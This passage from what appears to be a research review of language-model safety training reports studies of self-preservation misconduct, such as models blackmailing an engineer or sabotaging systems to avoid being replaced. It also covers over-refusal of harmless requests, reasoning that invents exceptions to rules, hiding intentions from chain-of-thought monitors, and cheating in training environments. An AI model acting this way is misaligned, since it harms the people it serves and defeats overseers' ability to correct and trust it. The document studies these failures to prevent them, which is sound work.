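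The researchers then looked for the point in the chain where the outcome was decided. For each model, they used 32 prompts that led to different outcomes in different chains. In a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often decided whether the model refused or complied. One opening could lead to consistent refusal, and another with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistent compliance. This resembles the shallow change that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, except that the critical words come at the start of the reasoning instead of the answer.

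The outcome became settled more gradually in gpt-oss-20b than in the Llama model. This may be because gpt-oss-20b was trained to reason about safety, while the Llama model has no documented training of that kind, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Reciting rules and finding exceptions

Even when a model's reasoning determines its answer, the model may apply a rule without understanding the rule's purpose. Mowshowitz considers deliberative alignment a good way to teach a model a fixed set of written rules, but would be alarmed if it were a developer's main strategy. A model that follows the rules closely will still go wrong where the rules are wrong or don't cover the case.

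Khursheed and colleagues used a constitution with five rules, which included avoiding serious harm and preferring six particular cheeses. They trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about the constitution, on examples of reasoning about it, and with a reward for following it. Afterward, the models almost always chose a listed cheese, and one version cited its constitution when asked why. A rule's content may therefore matter little to whether a model can learn to invoke it, so invoking a rule about harm is not much evidence that a model understands harm.

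The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm whenever a request came in one specific form. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then and roughly caught up after another 60 steps. These models reasoned that their rules did not cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. Reminding them of the constitution did not restore their refusals. They still referred to the rules, but mostly to explain why the rules didn't apply.

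That experiment rewarded harmful answers on purpose. Yong and Bach found similar excuses without any such reward, and report them in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025). They studied reasoning models that developers had made by training safe chat models on mathematics, science or code. The chat models complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, but the reasoning models complied with 60% to 95%. (The threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.)

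In 20% to 60% of these failures, the model justified complying in its reasoning, for example by assuming without evidence that the user had an innocent purpose. In more than 85% of such cases, it had first written that the request was harmful or illegal. The models also labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly, although that test included no harmless requests.

Yong and Bach measured the internal signal of harm and the tendency to comply in one of these models, s1.1-7B. In an example they followed sentence by sentence, the harm signal weakened after the excuses while the tendency to comply grew. Strengthening the harm signal at that point could bring back refusals. Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the model's training raised its refusal rate on safety benchmarks above 95%, which suggests that it could already detect most of the harm. But when Xie and colleagues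 trained s1.1-7B on ten examples, it began refusing many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so a developer who uses this remedy should also test for over-refusal.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a failure even later in the reasoning. The researchers trained a probe to estimate whether a model was about to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced harmful compliance to below 10%.

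The probe was trained on refusals of AdvBench prompts and answers to ordinary conversation, so its high readings may partly reflect alarming subject matter. The effect of disabling the heads is stronger evidence that something was suppressing refusals, although a general increase in refusals could produce similar results on harmful prompts.

How thoroughly a model considers a risk also seems to matter. *RAPO* (2026) attributes some failures to complex requests that lead to long reasoning, very little of which is about safety. In tests of AI agents, *AURA-Eval* (2026) found the largest improvement when models explicitly assessed a risk rather than only noticing it. Leading models then took unsafe actions 33 to 67 percentage points less often. These are correlations, and the risks that models assess properly may be the ones that are easier to recognise. In scenarios with no safe way to finish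 the task, about 20% of the leading models' outputs did not mention the risk.

### SFT or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts instead of imitating another model's reasoning, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which might help it generalise. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two methods on the same STAR-1 prompts. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests in many categories of risk, a DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.59 with SFT and to 0.66 with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 with SFT and to 0.58 with reinforcement learning.

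SFT also transferred poorly between model families. Training on STAR-1, whose reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the DeepSeek model's average score on another safety benchmark by 0.39. It raised the score of an IBM model with a different architecture by only 0.02, although that model was safer to begin with.

The advantage of reinforcement learning in this study is modest, and the evaluation has two important gaps. The safety benchmarks do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the study did not include attacks tailored to the models.

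Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, show why the first gap matters. When they used reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone, the model learned to earn the reward without reasoning. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too.

Their solution was to mix in ordinary requests and harmless look-alikes, and to score them differently:

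reward = f × s for a harmful prompt
reward = f × h for a harmless prompt

Here f is 1 if the response has the proper reasoning format and 0 otherwise, s measures the safety of the answer, and h measures its helpfulness. A model that refuses everything now loses reward on harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues started with only light SFT so the model would still try varied reasoning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than versions trained with SFT or direct preference optimisation, and its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly.

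Reinforcement learning does not remove all of a model's old behavior, though. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small chat models on safety reasoning from seven reasoning models of various sizes. The trained models still gave unsafe answers, including to many requests that they answered safely in more than half of eight attempts. They differed least from their original versions on the unsafe answers. This pattern continued after reinforcement learning, so the training seems to have added a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one.

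Reinforcement learning looks somewhat better than SFT alone if the training includes harmless prompts. Almost all the open evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Computation, ability and over-refusal

Reasoning takes extra computation on every request. A model that writes 400 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token refusal generates 21 times as many tokens as one that gives the same refusal immediately. Kim and colleagues' model used more tokens on ambiguous prompts, where the extra computation is most likely to help.

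Pathmanathan and Huang reduced unsafe answers further by generating eight responses and choosing the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. Harmful compliance fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. But generation takes eight times as much compute, and scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge.

The source of the safety reasoning used in training affects a model's other abilities. When Qwen2.5-14B learned safety reasoning from a teacher model with only 1.5 billion parameters, it lost 48% to 57% of its general performance. STAR-S, which trains a model on its own reasoning, left average scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged.

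Over-refusal varies widely between methods. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that SafeChain, a dataset of safety reasoning, reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection, while a method called R2D refused most harmful requests and many harmless ones. After STAR-S training, the DeepSeek model refused 11.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and Qwen3 refused 14.1%. A model that considers only reasons to refuse tends to refuse too often, and when Wu and colleagues left out the general rules about being helpful, these rates rose to 15.9% and 18.7%, with little change in safety.

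### Keeping the reasoning useful to monitors

Developers also read a model's reasoning, usually with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour that its final answer would not reveal. If training rewards reasoning for looking safe, the model may learn to write safe-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses such a reward. A judge gives the reasoning half a point for covering every key risk on a list and another half for containing nothing harmful. A model could earn both halves by reciting memorised text.

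A 2025 experiment cited by Khursheed and colleagues supports this concern. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions. Many developers therefore do not reward or penalize the reasoning, although SFT on safety reasoning still shapes what the model writes.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. Khursheed and colleagues left it out, and later trained their models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models trained on the constitution than by gpt-oss-20b. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning can produce self-serving reasoning that misleads monitors, which can accept a plausible argument for breaking a rule just as the model does.

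A model may also reason about the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. Monitors can detect such reasoning only if the model writes it down.

Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage to keep a model's reasoning informative. It increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, it restored most or all of the usefulness each had lost. In models without that loss, it still helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour. The method makes reasoning more predictive of what a model will do, but a monitor still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

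## Teaching principles through documents and advice

A model that can recite a rule may still find reasons not to follow it if it hasn't learned the rule's purpose. Developers have therefore tried to teach models the reasons behind good behaviour, using examples that include those reasons and documents about how the model should act. The two main studies, both from May 2026, measure misconduct by a model working as an agent, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. But they address a problem that safety fine-tuning shares, which is that examples of the right behaviour don't specify the reason for it.

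### Why Claude misbehaved as an agent

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and had the means to blackmail him. Some models blackmailed him, including models in the Claude 4 family. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated the cause and changed its training.

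The researchers concluded that such behaviour came mostly from a gap in the training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary conversation in which the model had no tools. When it had to act on its own, it seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story, and many such stories are science fiction about dangerous machines.

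Two observations support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Misconduct also fell during further reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if reinforcement learning had been the cause. The explanation resembles the mismatch account of refusals, in which safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle.

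### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Training a model on situations very similar to the tests reduced its misconduct only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well in such scenarios. The model's average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%.

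The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions were for the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, much as deliberative alignment deletes the policy. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

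In both sets of transcripts, the AI declined to do wrong. In the first set it often just ignored the unethical option, while in the second it gave more thought to its ethical obligations. A transcript in which an AI ignores an opportunity for sabotage fits many rules, including "finish the assigned task" and "don't touch other systems". If the transcript also includes an explanation of why sabotage would be wrong, most of these rules no longer fit.

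Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this but doesn't completely isolate the reasons. The researchers also asked for openness and deference to people in the extra instructions, so some of the better transcripts may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. The amount of data did not cause the difference, since the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

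### Advice to people facing dilemmas

A model that does well after training on situations like the test may have learned only how to behave in those situations. The researchers therefore built a dataset that looked very different from the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a power grid's head of cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Claude asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off thousands of customers and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it, but does not choose a threshold.

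Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct to about 1%. (*Teaching Claude Why* gives this as zero in its introduction.) Training on transcripts resembling the tests reached the same rate only when the researchers increased the transcripts from about 30 million tokens to 85 million, 28 times the amount of advice. The model trained on advice also did best for overall misaligned behaviour on an earlier version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations than the three tests.

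Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models differ in other ways too, but this example shows that training close to a test can make the test less informative.

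Claude itself produced the advice dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave and why, into sections.
2. Invent situations related to each section in which someone needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the draft and improve it, for example by making it sound more like a real person.
5. Write a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
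6. Reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

When the researchers left out the fourth step, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. When they left out the sixth, it was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. The advice itself therefore did little, and nearly all of the improvement depended on the rewritten answers.

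One likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 4, the model the researchers were training, also wrote the first drafts. A model already gives its own typical answers a fairly high probability, so training on them changes it little. Rewriting the drafts added something new, because the model could compare each finished answer with the text it was supposed to reflect and correct what it had missed. This kind of self-teaching works only if the model is better at judging answers than at writing them.

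That can't be the whole explanation, because responses written with added instructions but not rewritten had cut misconduct to 3% when the scenarios resembled the tests. Perhaps an example that closely resembles the test only needs to teach the model what to do in that situation. Advice about a power grid can affect whether a model blackmails someone only if the advice expresses a principle that applies to both situations.

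All these datasets trained Claude's explanations to users, with its private reasoning turned off. This avoids teaching the model to make its private reasoning look good, which is one risk of safety reasoning data.

### Documents and stories about an AI's character

If explanations help, a developer can also teach the constitution itself. Kutasov and colleagues did this with synthetic blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss it. Claude generated about a hundred types of document, divided each into subtypes, and drafted several documents for each subtype. A new instance of Claude rewrote every draft, and a final check removed those that didn't fit the constitution. The researchers then had a pretrained model learn to predict these documents like any other text, and followed this with a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on conversations.

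The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of documents and many stories about admirable AIs. The starting rate was much higher than the 22% in the other experiments because the starting model and the test were different. The two results don't show whether documents or advice work better.

Many of the stories showed a character handling an ordinary difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail. They narrated the character's thoughts as well as its actions, and often showed it setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

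Models also learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations. When the researchers turned each document into a question and answer, models trained on these conversations recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models acquire most of their factual knowledge from documents in pretraining and use conversations mainly to learn how to apply it.

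A model could memorize a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different mixtures. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 did too, so even the full training had not entirely connected the description of Claude to the model's own behaviour.

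The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. All the models behaved better after this training, and those that had learned from the documents still behaved better than the others.

Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a finite set of situations and can't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies' models may respond differently. They don't fully understand why the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

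### Identical demonstrations, different values

Anthropic's documents and demonstrations mostly taught the same values, so it is hard to tell what the documents contributed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the two with an experiment about cheese. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model specification (or "spec") is a document like Anthropic's constitution.

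The researchers wrote two specifications. Both included the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a fondness for American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

The two models' answers then reflected different values on subjects the conversations had never mentioned. The first model's answers favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second's were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Midtraining followed by general fine-tuning, without the cheese conversations, had a weaker effect.

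A simple formula shows why documents could matter so much here. Let A be the hypothesis that the right value is affordability, B the hypothesis that it is patriotism, and D the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after the demonstrations, and the first factor on the right is the odds before them. If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the second factor is 1 and the odds do not change. If a learner's earlier reading favoured affordability by nine to one, the odds will still be nine to one after any number of conversations about cheese. This calculation describes the problem that the word rule and the harm rule posed for refusals, although neural networks don't carry it out.

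The experiment has proved only partly reproducible. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it as closely as they could with six models. They pointed out that documents praising American culture might make a model more patriotic whatever came afterwards. To test whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, they calculated

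(score with both − score with conversations only) − (score with documents only − score with neither)

If documents raise a score by 10 points without the conversations and by 25 points with them, the result is 15, because only the additional 15 points reflect a change in what the conversations taught. Of the 12 results (two values for each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In the Llama model, the effect appeared for patriotism but not for affordability. Each condition used a single training run, and some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, so the replication is not decisive either. Documents can change how a model interprets its examples, but at this scale the effect is small and varies between models.

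### From cheese to misconduct

Li and colleagues also tested their method on agentic misconduct. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They midtrained models on documents about this specification, then trained them on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, each model acted as a company's email agent, encountered evidence that it might be replaced, and could do something harmful to prevent this.

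| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misconduct | Qwen3-32B, misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a baseline modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that normally follows, so the full method might do better. Midtraining followed by training on conversations without written reasoning also beat this baseline in both models. This result is useful to developers who rely on a model's reasoning for monitoring and therefore want to avoid shaping it directly.

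Baines and colleagues tested the released versions of these models and found rates of 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3 after the full training. These are close to the original figures, so the main result is much more secure than the one about cheese.

The advantage of midtraining on documents depends on how many conversations the developer can supply. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations lacked written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they included it. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct without midtraining. Either the documents only reduced the number of conversations needed to teach the same thing, or the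 test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

The specification also directly addressed the temptation in the test, which was to avoid being replaced. Carrying its lessons over from conversations to tool use is generalisation, but it's a smaller step than applying a general principle to a kind of harm the specification never discusses. The models in these tests had also already gone through instruction training, as one of the researchers explained in an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. The intended method trains a model on the documents before it has learned to act as an assistant.

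### Rules, subrules and explanations

Developers disagree about whether a specification should contain detailed rules or explain the values behind a few rules. Precise rules can't cover every case, but values, which apply more widely, may be too vague to constrain a model. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second divided each rule into many subrules, and the third explained the reasons for each rule at about the same length as the subrules. The researchers used the same amount of training for each.

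Both the subrules and the explanations reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference between them was in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Khursheed and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they rewarded models for breaking a constitution, and the models reasoned that their rules didn't apply. A model that knows a rule's purpose can use it to recognise a false exception, because the purpose still applies when the wording seems not to. However, Li and colleagues did not reward their models for finding exceptions, so their result shows that explanations reduce spontaneous excuses but gives little evidence of whether they still work under sustained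 pressure.

### How well the lessons hold

Real training data is rarely consistent, so a principle is useful only if a model retains it despite some contrary examples. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Under its charter, the model must share the work fairly, without considering cost, while a rival policy is to choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents that included discussion of the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

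When the two policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. A model trained on this version followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The formula for the cheese experiment makes this reversal less surprising. The cheapest-crew policy fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 98% of them. Suppose a learner starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the charter, then sees an example that has a probability of 0.1 under the charter and 0.9 under the cheapest-crew policy. The odds become even after one such example and reverse after two, and this dataset had 164 examples that didn't fit the charter. The model's conclusion was reasonable given its examples, but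 it wasn't the one its developers would have wanted. Teaching principles is therefore not a reliable way to make up for mistakes in the training data.

The same researchers repeated Li and colleagues' misconduct experiment with contrary examples mixed in. When 2% of the examples were contrary, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate after midtraining rose from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% without midtraining. When 20% were contrary, the midtrained model's rate returned to 67%, where it had been before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary. Principles from documents therefore offer some protection, but how much depends on the model.

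A second experiment with the charter comes closer to testing whether a model can extend its reasons to new cases. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. Reading about a rule helped, but much less than seeing it applied, so some of what looks like learning from principles may be learning from examples in the documents.

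Later training can also weaken what documents teach. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behaved well, and the other on a similar number in which they behaved badly. Both then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training. They still differed on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, but they scored about the same on most tests with realistic conversations. On tests of agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model not trained on such documents.

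*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found a similar loss. A model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of that value, compared with 40% for instruction tuning, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that the benefits persist, but the experiments differed in what followed the documents. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training supported the documents. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, and its documents described what fictional AIs did in particular scenarios without setting out a full specification. Li and colleagues found that midtraining alone was far less effective than midtraining with demonstrations. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*,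 which applied both stages to Gemini 3 Flash, likewise credits the conversations with making the new traits hold up in unfamiliar situations. Documents seem to work best when they help a model interpret later examples, and to do much less without them.

Anthropic's researchers consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team now focuses more on immediate safety problems, including predicting how training will change a model's behaviour. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. *Teaching Claude Why* showed that some training data generalizes far better than other data, but not that developers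 can predict how far a particular dataset will generalize.

### From misconduct to harmful requests

An agent that considers blackmail has to resist a harmful way of reaching its own goal, while a chatbot that receives a harmful request has to recognise someone else's intent, which is sometimes disguised.

In the misconduct tests, models seldom misbehaved because they failed to recognise harm. One model in Kutasov and colleagues' examples wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but decided that its main goal came first. After training on advice, the model considered the same option and rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. The training appears to have changed how much weight the model gave to a known wrong more than what it recognised as wrong.

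The lesson therefore probably applies best to refusals that fail in the same way. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied often wrote that a request was harmful and then gave an excuse for complying, and training that explains why such excuses fail might help. It seems less likely to help when a request's unusual form hides the harm, because the model must recognize the harm before it can apply a principle against causing it.

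There is some direct evidence that explanations help with refusals. In the *Refuse without Refusal* experiments, models trained on explanations without stock refusal sentences answered far more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The explanations briefly stated what was wrong with a request. They were much simpler than the advice in Anthropic's data but, like that advice, they reduced the number of rules that fit the examples.

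One of Anthropic's experiments connects the two problems in the opposite direction. Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement learning on conversations that mostly contained harmful requests. They then added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and made the system prompts more varied, but left the requests unchanged. With these changes, misconduct in the agent tests fell faster during training. Training on harmful requests can therefore improve an agent's conduct, at least when the training conversations look a little more like an agent's work.

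Neither study shows that advice or documents improve a model's response to disguised harmful requests, or measures whether a model becomes less willing to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. An agent that avoided every drastic action would do very well on the blackmail test, so a low rate of misconduct could partly reflect general caution.

### Teaching about harm during pretraining

Developers can intervene even earlier by changing the text a model first learns from, most simply by filtering out dangerous material. A model that has never read how to make a weapon will be less able to explain it, whatever its later training. Filtering also has an advantage over refusals, because further fine-tuning can't supply the missing knowledge unless the new data contains it.

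Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue for addressing safety during pretraining because it is very difficult to make a model forget harmful information once it has learned it. In their view, safety fine-tuning leaves the information in place and only makes the model less likely to use it. They used two classifiers to score web text for harm from 0 to 5, and kept the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. As a result, a mistake by either classifier could flag a harmless page.

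Discarding everything they had flagged would also have removed history and science that a model ought to know, so they used a language model to rewrite harmful pages with an explanation of the harm. In one example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and how racism led to it. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

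The researchers turned the most harmful pages into two further kinds of training text. In the first, someone made a harmful request and received a polite refusal with a reason. The speakers' names varied so the lesson would not depend on the labels "User" and "Assistant". The second presented the same lessons as educational articles. The researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful passages, which taught the model to predict the tag where such content appeared. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure could favour continuations that made the tag less likely.

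Together, these measures reduced a 1.7-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering its scores on standard tests of ability. The model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The refusals followed a set pattern in which the speaker acknowledged the request, declined and then explained. The model may therefore have learned some of the same shortcut that stock sentences teach in fine-tuning. The drop in compliance reflects several methods combined and does not by itself show how much the model learned about harm.

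Maini and colleagues also found that a model that learned the tag only during fine-tuning stopped associating it with harmful text after further training on harmless data. This supports their case for starting early, but a model could still predict the tag from alarming words without understanding the harm, just as a probe can.

Filtering changes what a model can do, while teaching it about harm is meant to change what it chooses to do. A pharmacy that stocks no opioids can't supply them to an addict, but its staff don't learn which prescriptions to question. A model without dangerous knowledge may likewise fail to help with a harmful request without recognizing the harm. It may try to answer and get the details wrong, and filtering will not have prepared it to recognize the harm if the user supplies the missing information.

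Removing too much text about harm from the pretraining data could make it harder for a model to recognise harm. The probing studies suggest that models learn to represent harm during pretraining, presumably in part from text about injury, fraud and cruelty. A model that had read no such text would have little to teach it what these things are or why people object to them. A developer can avoid this by removing only technical instructions for the most dangerous acts and keeping the far larger body of writing about what those acts do to people.

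## Training with preferences, rewards or internal representations

Advice, documents and written reasoning all change the text a model learns to predict. A developer can also change the objective, which determines what training rewards or penalises. Imitation gives a model full credit for the right refusal, even if the model used a shortcut to produce it. Some other objectives are harder to satisfy with a shortcut.

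### What each objective adds to imitation

SFT raises the probability of a good answer and ignores the other answers the model might give. Preference training adds a worse answer for comparison. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does this by adding a second term to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss + β log[1 + odds(y⁻) / odds(y⁺)], where odds(y) = p(y) / [1 − p(y)]

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and β sets how much the comparison counts. The probability p(y) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it can be high for both answers. Suppose it is 0.9 for a refusal and 0.8 for a harmful answer. The SFT loss is then only 0.11 per token. But the odds are 9 and 4, so the logarithm in the second term is 0.37. If training lowers the harmful answer's probability to 0.3, the logarithm falls to 0.05. ORPO therefore keeps making the harmful answer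 less likely after the model has nearly stopped learning from imitation.

The comparison shows the model what a bad answer looks like, but both answers respond to the same request. If every pair involves a harmful request with alarming words and the refusal always wins, the rule "refuse requests with alarming words" fits the data as well as "refuse harmful requests". To separate the two rules, the developer needs pairs in which the refusal is the worse answer.

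A reward applies to the model's own answers, so training can correct mistakes that nobody thought to include in the examples. Training can also target the model's activations, requiring them to contain a signal of harm when the model reads a harmful request. A loss on the answer's words can't measure whether that signal is present.

### Imitation, reasoning and preferences compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways to train the same models: plain SFT, SFT on reasoning that justifies each decision, and ORPO. They describe all three starting models as base models, but they also call Qwen3-8B a reasoning model, so it may already have had some chat training. They tested the models on 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, some plain and some disguised, and 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The last column covers harmless prompts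 from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT, harmful compliance | WildJailbreak, harmful compliance | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Plain SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before training | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
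| Plain SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Plain SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT on Llama produced the pattern that critics of refusal training predict. The model complied with nearly half of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak and refused nearly 60% of the harmless questions in XSTest. If every response that was not harmful counts as a refusal, Youden's J for these two benchmarks is −0.07, about what a model would score by refusing at random. It is 0.12 for SFT with reasoning and 0.44 for ORPO. (These are rough figures, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections.)

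When the harmful prompts come from WildJailbreak, ORPO has a higher J than SFT with reasoning on all three models. When they come from StrongREJECT, SFT with reasoning has the higher J on both Gemma (0.91 against 0.68) and Qwen (0.72 against 0.64).

Reasoning helped Llama greatly on StrongREJECT but made almost no difference on WildJailbreak. In one WildJailbreak example, reasoning didn't help because the model wrongly concluded that a request for misinformation was creative writing and therefore safe.

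The weaknesses also differed between models. After plain SFT, Llama was most vulnerable to disguises that reframed a request in ordinary language. It complied with 65% of requests in the worst group. Qwen was more vulnerable to requests whose text had been altered. Even after ORPO, it complied with 18.3% of requests in one such group. Each group contained only 60 prompts.

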